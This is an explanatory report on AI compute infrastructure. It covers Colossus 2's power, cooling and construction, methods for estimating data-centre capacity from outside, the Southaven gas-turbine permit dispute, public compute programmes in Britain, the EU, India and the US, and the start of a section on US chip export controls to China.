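Most of the engineering in an AI data centre goes into getting electricity to the chips and heat away from them. The chips sit in metal cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Engineers pack the chips this tightly to speed up the exchange of data between them, and network links connect the racks. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended share prospectus, describes the company's data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, as part of a single "coherent" training cluster. This implies that chips in different buildings can work on the same job.

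Air cannot carry away this much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to cooling equipment outdoors. Some sites use evaporative towers, which lose much of the water to the air. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled equipment, which blows outside air over coils and can reuse the water.

Electricity normally comes from the grid through a substation, with diesel generators as backup. To get power sooner, xAI also installed natural gas turbines in Southaven and a large bank of batteries next to the data centre.

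### From megawatts to chips

*IT power* is the electrical capacity that a site's computing equipment needs, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates it to the number of chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the memory, ordinary processors and networking in its server. The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

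SpaceX's prospectus gives the other two numbers. Its first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of server power, and the second had 110,000 chips and 220 MW. A third phase was to add at least 220,000 chips and 400 MW. That makes 440,000 chips and 830 MW, or 1.89 kilowatts per chip. An outsider who knew only the site's IT power and the type of chip could work backwards:

946 MW ÷ 1.14 ÷ 1.89 kW ≈ 440,000 chips

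That would fill about 6,100 of Nvidia's standard racks. Each chip has a peak speed of about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly 2.5 times an H100's, which gives the total of 1.112 million H100-equivalents.

The power figures also help to settle whether the first 110,000 "GB200 processors" in SpaceX's prospectus are single GPUs or pairs. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module containing two GPUs, so the total could be 220,000 GPUs. But a rack of 72 GPUs uses more than 100 kilowatts, or at least 2.8 kilowatts for each pair. SpaceX's figures work out to only 1.9 kilowatts per processor, so it must be counting single GPUs.

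The 946 MW excludes cooling and other overheads. By default, Epoch AI adds 20% for companies such as Google and Amazon and 40% for others. Adding 40% would bring the peak demand of Colossus 2 to about 1,320 MW. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the site, $35.8 billion, also relies on a rule of thumb. It assumes $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and power equipment. Servers and networks come to about $56,000 per chip.

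### How fast it went up

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the construction through dated satellite images, drone pictures and company statements.

| Date | State of the site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Crews begin clearing land beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | First cluster running; turbines and batteries in place | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | Second cluster running | 490 MW | 556,000 |
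| June 2026 | Third phase running; roof of a third building half finished | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

The site therefore reached 946 MW in under sixteen months. Epoch AI puts the usual time for a gigawatt site at about 2.1 years, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to 3.6 years. xAI saved time at Memphis because it already had a building and did not wait for the grid to supply all its power.

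OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is now almost as large as Colossus 2. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The site covers 875 acres, and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, its IT power rose from 421 MW to 824 MW in October and November 2026, bringing the site to its full planned size and 1.019 million H100-equivalents. Like Colossus 2, it began with gas turbines on site, and its developers plan to draw more power from the Texas grid, which has plenty of wind power.

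Meta's Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is still under construction. Epoch AI expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, 3.3 times the present capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Hyperion will have 1,632 MW of IT power, only 1.7 times as much as Colossus 2. The rest of the gain has to come from newer chips that do more work per watt, so the forecast depends on both chip makers and Meta's builders keeping to schedule.

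The industry as a whole shows the same improvement. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power. Together, these rates imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computation per watt each year.

Worldwide, new computing capacity from chip sales doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth was faster in 2023, but even at the current rate, roughly half of all the AI computing capacity ever sold is less than nine months old, so a government would have to repeat any census of chips often. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database can draw a total of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Their average use is typically 60–80% of capacity.

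### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's work is the best public test of Sastry and colleagues' claim that large clusters are detectable, because its researchers have no inspection powers.

They find sites through news reports, company announcements and permit records, and sometimes by searching satellite images for freshly cleared land. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The researchers then count the cooling units and measure the fans. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they have worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The estimate follows from a second formula:

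IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

A Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

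Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 500 MW probably has between about 360 and 700 MW. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had used some of the same figures to tune it.

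An estimate is much firmer when it draws on several kinds of evidence. At Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, estimates of IT power were about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the generating equipment, close to the 946 MW implied by SpaceX's chip counts. The researchers already had SpaceX's figures when they made these estimates, so the three results are not fully independent. But the prospectus only announced the last phase of expansion, and the images gave good reason to think that SpaceX had finished it on time.

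The method can also go badly wrong. Epoch AI once took the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside at all, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. (Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.)

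Power is also much easier to observe than computing capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised its view of which chips were in a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China. Its estimate of the site's compute fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, but its power estimate barely changed, from 199 MW to 197 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes another Huawei site in China, which has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only about 7% of the compute. An observer who assumed the site used Nvidia chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of two or more.

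Epoch AI estimates that it has found 46% of the world's AI computing capacity so far, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is in sites too small to be noticed, and Epoch's coverage is least complete outside the United States.

The claim that large compute is detectable fits sites like Colossus 2 well, since its owner made little effort to hide it. But much of the evidence was public because American law required companies to apply for permits and publish a prospectus, and many countries publish far less. Even with a complete record of the buildings, outsiders could not always tell who was using the chips, because contracts between AI companies and their landlords are often secret.

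### The gas turbines in Southaven

In the United States, a company that wants to run large gas turbines usually needs an air permit that limits their pollution. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it could run turbines in Southaven without one for up to twelve months, according to Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025). The department considered the turbines mobile because they stood on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

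The company installed 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW between August and December. It also applied to build a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) puts that plant's capacity at up to 1,240 MW and its potential greenhouse gas emissions at more than 6 million tons a year.

State regulators approved the permanent plant on 10 March 2026. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week earlier. The timing does not show that the meeting affected the decision.

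In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the federal Clean Air Act over the temporary turbines. By July their number had grown to 69, and SpaceXAI agreed with the state to remove all of them, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. The company said this would take a year. Hardiman (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant* that the agreement also provides for emissions monitoring.

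On 19 October the court refused the US Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's case. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's attempt. She accepted that the state had told the company it needed no permit, but held that this advice did not bind a federal court. She also held that a power plant on trailers is not a mobile source under the applicable federal rules. The ruling lets the case go forward but does not decide its outcome. Eleven days later, after a two-day hearing, Mississippi's permit board upheld its approval of the permanent plant (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

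Despite this, the data centre's capacity quadrupled between October 2025 and June 2026, while the company was running turbines without air permits. The possible fines are small compared with the value of starting early. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million, little more than a day's rent under Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be about $1.2 billion, or one month's rent. The state may also fine the company $6.1 million over alleged breaches of its water permits, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). An order to install pollution controls or switch off turbines would affect the site more than any of these fines.

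### Permits, power lines and voters

Federal policy has mostly aimed to speed up construction. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, on condition that developers used clean power to run them. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available for AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, among other projects. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. These measures matter less for Colossus 2, which is on private land and needs most of its permits from state and local officials.

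Grid connections can take longer than permits. Before a utility connects a customer that uses as much power as a city, it has to study whether its power plants and lines can meet the demand, and it often has to build more. Developers add to the delay by applying in several places for the same data centre. A 2025 Texas law requires customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the study and disclose similar applications elsewhere in the state. It also lets the grid operator cut off newly connected large customers in an emergency. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the federal energy regulator to write national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW to transmission lines.

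Developers can sometimes get power sooner by agreeing to use less when demand is high. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a data centre cuts its demand sharply for 1–5% of the year, so the utility doesn't have to build capacity for the hour of highest demand. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the developers of the largest proposed sites intend to avoid the queue for a grid connection by running their own power plants off the grid. People living nearby are then exposed to the plants' pollution and noise, as in Southaven.

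According to the NAACP's complaint, tens of thousands of people live, work, worship or go to school near the Southaven turbines, and the share of them who are Black is much higher than in the country as a whole. The organisation estimates that the turbines could emit up to 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, each year. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that a woman gave up her plan to retire to her family's property after turbines began running across the street. A study publicised in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) estimated that the permanent plant would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. The center represents the NAACP in court, and both the study's findings and the emissions figure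 are projections. Monitoring under the July agreement should provide better evidence.

Cost is a grievance too. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that the utility Entergy has backed away from a promise that its other customers would not pay for the power plants and lines serving Meta's project in Louisiana.

The companies' main arguments are investment and jobs, though most of the 3,000 jobs at Abilene in 2025 were in construction and will end when the site is finished. In the Southaven case, xAI's defence is that it relied on what the state regulator had told it. National figures also give the industry some support. In late 2025 AI data centres used about 1% of US electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning. All US data centres together directly used 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, about 0.05% of what farming used. But Epoch AI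 projected that AI's share of electricity could reach 5% in 2027, and a small national share does not help people who live beside the turbines or pay higher bills.

Harress reports that voters across the United States overwhelmingly rejected data-centre projects in local ballots on 3 November 2026.

These votes bind only the places that held them, so a developer can look for another place whose officials want a data centre. A few days earlier, Musk had announced two more for Southaven. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put its turbines on the Mississippi side of the state line because approval was likely to come faster there.

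## Publicly funded compute for researchers: Britain, the EU, India and the United States

Epoch AI estimates the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, more than universities and most governments can afford. Several governments therefore fund compute on a smaller scale and provide it free or at low prices to researchers and young companies. Britain buys its own supercomputers, and India subsidises the rental of privately owned chips. The EU is adding industry-led sites to its public machines. The United States has relied partly on computing time from companies.

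### What researchers have to work with

University researchers usually share a campus or regional machine. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), says a typical one has a few hundred data-centre GPUs and that delays are often long. One person's share is much smaller. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a paper on training models with academic resources, includes a survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for renting cloud chips (cited in Allen and Taufer, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 2026).

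Four H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would complete about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, training GPT-3, a 2020 model, would take six years. Allen and Taufer note that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia.

Good chips are still scarce two years after the survey. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) describes Bede, a machine that several universities in northern England share. In August, demand for its newer Nvidia chips exceeded capacity, while its V100s, a model from 2017, had spare capacity. The university encouraged its researchers to try the V100s.

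Access to compute also differs widely between countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* found that Europe and North America had 60% of the world's installed servers and 17% of its people.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource, or AIRR, opened in July 2025 with two supercomputers. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. Each GH200 includes a GPU with the same peak speed as an H100. Dawn's chips each have about 85% of that speed on paper, so the two machines together come to about 6,300 H100-equivalents. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about $300 million, according to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*

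Access is free, but the work must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country. Applicants request GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. The table lists the main routes to access over the past year, with figures from the government guide and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. UKRI is the public body that funds most British research. The last column converts each grant into the equivalent number of chips running continuously.

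| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours | Period | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users from universities, companies and other bodies | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 |
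| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | Projects in priority sciences, such as fusion and medicine | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Up to 160 for a year |

The largest grant, 1.4 million hours, would be worth about $2.8 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. At 40% utilisation it provides 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times GPT-3's training compute and about a nineteenth of Llama 3.1 405B's.

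A UKRI committee chooses among the applications. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that applications are ranked by quality and checked against government priorities. About three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research, including work at Oxford on personalised cancer vaccines and at Imperial College London on an early blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Most of the rest goes to small and medium-sized companies.

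In November 2026, the government published its first evaluation of AIRR, by the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and that about two-fifths of all users said their access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion study estimated that Britain's spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1 of public money. Both findings need some caution, because the users were describing their own success and AIRR had been open for little more than a year, so the estimated return must depend heavily on future benefits.

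There is stronger evidence that researchers want to use the machines. Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity, and 87% of its users said in a May 2026 survey that they couldn't have done their work without free access. Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund for AI companies, also gives start-ups time on AIRR. The fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million in a year. Free computing time encourages people to ask for more than they need, so these requests probably overstate what start-ups would pay for.

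Salmon also describes a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, which is hard to believe as it stands. Technopolis estimates British demand for AI compute at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year now and 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the lowest figure would require 3.8 million H100s running all year, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, which would be about 5 billion hours a year, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply.

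### The twentyfold expansion

The government has promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. It has set aside over £1 billion for this and up to £750 million for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to a press release by the technology department, DSIT (2026).

UKTN (2025) gives the target as 420 "AI exaFLOPS". One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. The measure is based on 8-bit numbers and a technique for skipping zeros, each of which doubles a chip's peak speed. By this measure, an H100 has a peak speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second, so the target is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

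Progress so far is modest. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in an April 2026 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the number of chips in both machines had not changed since the launch. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tracker, counts 22 of the 420 exaFLOPS as delivered. Its total covers only two sites with published figures, so it probably omits Zenith, a new Cambridge machine that uses AMD chips. Zenith began early service in August 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. EPCC (2026), which will run the Edinburgh machine, is still choosing a supplier and expects service to begin in early 2028.

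Britain's target of a twentyfold increase over five years requires its compute to grow about 1.8-fold a year, while the computing power of new chips sold worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both rates hold, Britain will meet its target but have a smaller share of the world's compute than it had in 2025.

### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU). EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes AI factories as hubs that use these machines to develop AI models for fields such as health, manufacturing and climate. Start-ups, larger companies and scientists apply for computing time through regular calls.

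JUPITER, in Germany, is the largest of the machines, with about 24,000 GH200 chips, equivalent to about as many H100s. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places it among the ten most powerful systems in the world. That ranking measures scientific calculation on publicly reported machines, so it leaves out most of the clusters that AI companies use. A second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

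The planned gigafactories are much larger. The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) defines one as a site with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. An amended regulation that took effect on 20 January 2026 allows EuroHPC to support them, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). In July EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026) reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, which they hope will attract at least €20 billion more.

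Industry leads these projects. Groups of companies, public bodies and investors can apply. A site may be in one country or spread over several, according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires member states or other partners to at least match any extra EU money.

No gigafactory exists yet. EconoTimes expects the EU to select the winners in early 2027 (*EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*, 2026). Only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026).

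Even the full €30 billion may be too little for the planned gigafactories. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 works out to about $81,000 per chip, including buildings and power equipment. At that price, seven sites with 100,000 chips each would cost about $57 billion. The EU could build fewer sites, choose cheaper chips or wait for more private investment. With chips like those in Colossus 2, one gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity.

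### India's subsidised chip-hours

India began with no large public AI machine, and its government has mostly avoided building one. The IndiaAI Mission has a total budget of ₹10,372 crore (103.72 billion rupees), or a little over $1 billion, according to the Government of India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. The budget covers data, training and support for start-ups as well as compute.

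In India, private cloud companies bid to join a list of approved suppliers, and the government pays part of the rent when an eligible user hires their chips. Ten of nineteen bidders qualified in the first round. They offered 18,693 GPUs against a target of 10,000, according to a government answer in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). About three-quarters of the chips were already installed. The average bid was ₹115.85 an hour, 42% below the market price, which implies a market price of about ₹200.

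By March 2026 the list had grown to 38,231 GPUs. Users pay about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, perhaps a third of that earlier market price. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that 78 of the approved projects belonged to government entities and 46 to start-ups and other small firms. The mission also supports companies that build Indian AI models. India's Press Information Bureau reported in February 2026 that the mission had selected 12, including Sarvam AI, from more than 500 proposals.

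India would have six times as much public compute as Britain if every GPU on its list were an H100, but the first round included many slower chips. The listed chips are ones that companies have offered to rent out, and they may be idle or serving ordinary customers. According to the website veda.ng (2026), which draws on parliamentary answers, the mission had received ₹401 crore by February 2026, about 4% of its budget, and Parliament had been given no proof of use on the scale of the number of GPUs listed.

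A rough calculation from the spending suggests that researchers were not using most of the chips. In the first round, suppliers' average price was about ₹51 per GPU-hour above the ₹65 that users paid. Covering that difference for all 38,231 GPUs around the clock would cost about ₹1,700 crore a year, so the ₹401 crore would have lasted less than three months even if all of it had gone on compute. Lower bids in later rounds or delayed payments would change the estimate, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

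### NAIRR and the Genesis Mission

The US programme for academics is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). It started as a pilot in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners, and is now becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). The NSF, which leads it, has reported 12 federal agencies and 27 private and charitable organisations as partners. They contribute computing time, data, models and training, and NAIRR staff match each project with the available resources. NAIRR therefore has no fixed stock of chips to convert into H100-equivalents.

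The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run the permanent programme (Bruch, 2026). The centre will coordinate suppliers and support users. If it also had to buy compute, its entire budget of $7 million a year would rent only about 400 H100s at $2 an hour.

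The Energy Department has much larger plans. Its Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order, applies AI to fields such as fusion, materials and national security. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox, which was due in 2026, will have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice will have 100,000. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists a third machine, Lux, with about 10,000 AMD chips, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. These newer chips are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the three machines together would equal roughly 300,000 H100s.

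Lockwood notes that the mission began without additional funding and that the $293 million it offered for research in March 2026 was not new money. Instead, the department relies on companies to help build the machines. In GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright credits the mission with making partnerships faster and more flexible.

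NAIRR is open to researchers in any field of AI, whereas Genesis serves the department's own scientific goals. The first deadline for the $293 million came about six weeks after the call opened. Allen and Taufer point out that such a short deadline favours institutions that already have teams, partners and administrators.

### Public machines beside one commercial site

| Machine or programme | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Status in late 2026 |
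|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI and Dawn | 6,472 | 6,300 | 0.6% | Running |
| AIRR target for 2030 | Not fixed | 106,000 | 10% | Planned |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 24,000 | 2% | Running |
| One EU gigafactory | At least 100,000 | About 250,000 with current chips | 22% | Bidding |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 | Up to about 38,000 | 3% | On offer from private clouds |
| Equinox, Solstice and Lux | About 120,000 | 300,000 | 27% | Announced or under construction |
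| Colossus 2 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 100% | Running |

Critics say that public machines are too small for frontier training, and they are right about those now running. If Isambard-AI did nothing else, it would need nearly seven months to train Llama 3.1 405B and more than seven years to match Grok 4's training compute. Solstice is an exception. At the same utilisation, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about two months, but only if the Energy Department stopped all other work on the machine and used every chip for that one job.

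Much useful research needs far less compute. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, took under 10^23 FLOP, which is about 70,000 hours on an H100. One of Britain's Innovator grants would have covered that.

McIntosh-Smith accepts the gap with American companies but argues that a British model can still be "good enough" for many jobs. Olson's example is Cosine, a start-up that trains a language model on Isambard-AI for banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers. A bank could run the model on its own servers and keep its data in-house. It could already do this with a capable Chinese model, downloaded for free. Olson replies that British customers can influence what a domestic model learns, and that Isambard-AI also serves medical research. The second point is stronger, because a start-up could offer customers the same influence by adapting an open model.

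### Does more compute produce better research?

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. If that is right, governments might do better to spend money on people or data than on compute.

However, the study relies on poor records. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the model and the number of GPUs, and authors may also leave out failed or unpublished experiments. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) surveyed 229 first authors and could compare 140 papers with their authors' answers. In 46% of these cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Neither study can count the projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips, which matter most to the case for public compute.

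Supporters also hope that public compute will make safety research more independent. Companies that sell AI models have a financial interest in how dangerous people think the models are, and outsiders need their own machines to test the companies' claims. Some of this work is cheap. Removing Llama 2's safety training, for example, cost $200. Public compute lets researchers study open models in depth, but to do the same with a closed model they still need the developer to give them access to its parameters.

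Private gifts raise a similar problem. In October 2026 Nvidia donated computing power for AI research in Britain, which *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (Meese, 2026) describes as strengthening the country's position as a centre for AI regulation. Research that uses this computing power may be independent of AI developers, but it is less independent of Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips.

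### National autonomy on foreign chips

The argument for national autonomy in AI, or "sovereign" AI, grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. A country with its own computers could keep running other models if this happened again.

Critics of the sovereignty argument answer that public supercomputers still depend on American chips. Isambard-AI and JUPITER use Nvidia's, and Britain's two alternatives, Intel and AMD, are also American. Stan makes the same point about the EU's gigafactories. Olson replies that sovereignty is a matter of degree, since Nvidia itself depends on TSMC and ASML. A machine already in Bristol would also keep working if the United States stopped exports, though its owners would struggle to expand or replace it. States that want chips on a commercial scale, such as the United Arab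 Emirates, depend even more directly on American permission.

Britain is trying to reduce this dependence. Under a hardware plan announced in June 2026, it intends to spend about $1 billion on an AI supercomputer with British chips, according to ServerNews' *Великобритания потратит $1 млрд на ИИ-суперкомпьютер с британскими чипами* (2026). This would support domestic designers, but Britain has no factory that can make leading AI chips, so the chips would almost certainly be made abroad.

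### Building or renting

Publicly funded supercomputers age quickly. London Economics called Isambard-AI and Dawn two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, based on a November 2025 ranking that placed them 11th and 92nd. A year later, Salmon notes, they were 15th and 117th. Older chips remain useful for some work, as Bede's V100s are for scientific calculations that need high numerical precision, but AI researchers tend to queue for the new ones.

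A government could avoid this problem by renting chips or by giving researchers vouchers to spend with any cloud company. It would not need to find a site or a power supply, and its researchers could move to better hardware each year. India's experience also suggests that a large buyer can get a discount.

Building and renting are closer in cost than they appear. Renting Isambard-AI's chips at 90% use and $2 an hour would cost about $86 million a year, so the $300 million purchase price would cover three and a half years of rental. If the machine lasts five years, building is cheaper on those figures, but electricity and staff costs could remove much or all of the saving. The break-even point is more than four and a half years at $1.50 an hour and a little over two years at $3. Building makes most sense when a government is confident of keeping the machine busy, as Bristol has done.

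Renting also exposes a research budget to price changes, and GPU rents rose by about 30% in early 2026. Large jobs are harder to move to a rented service because they need thousands of chips on the same fast network. Hospitals may also not want patient records on a foreign company's servers. Small projects face few of these difficulties. Britain now uses both methods. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) added a call for cloud access in July 2026.

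Charging a fee is another way to ration computing time. India's users pay about a third of the market price, which gives them a reason not to waste it. McIntosh-Smith opposes fees for Isambard-AI because they would push out some socially valuable projects.

Vouchers and free computer access won't reach all researchers unless universities have staff who can write the applications and run the jobs. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Researchers at smaller institutions could also apply, but they often have heavier teaching loads and less help.

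## US limits on selling AI chips to China

Britain and the EU run their largest public AI machines on Nvidia chips, which the US government lets companies sell to US allies. The US ended that access for China in October 2022. It tightened its limits several times up to 2025 and has since partly relaxed them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. It announces in advance whether applications will face a "presumption of denial", which means it usually refuses them, or "case-by-case review", which means officials judge each sale on its merits. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over them because they are made with American software and equipment.

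### The 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia redesigned

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. It argued that China was using the technology to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and monitor its own population.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a limit on calculating speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) on exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, the A100, reached both. Nvidia responded with two chips that didn't need a licence because they exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. The first, the A800, calculated as fast as the A100. The second, the H800, was a version of the H100, which exchanged data at 900 GB/s.

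Slow links hinder training, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but good software can make up for much of this. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6-FLOP rule its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Meta achieved 38–43% with H100s, which have full-speed links. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster, but the slower links clearly did not prevent it from training a large model.

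### Total processing performance

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The main test became a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

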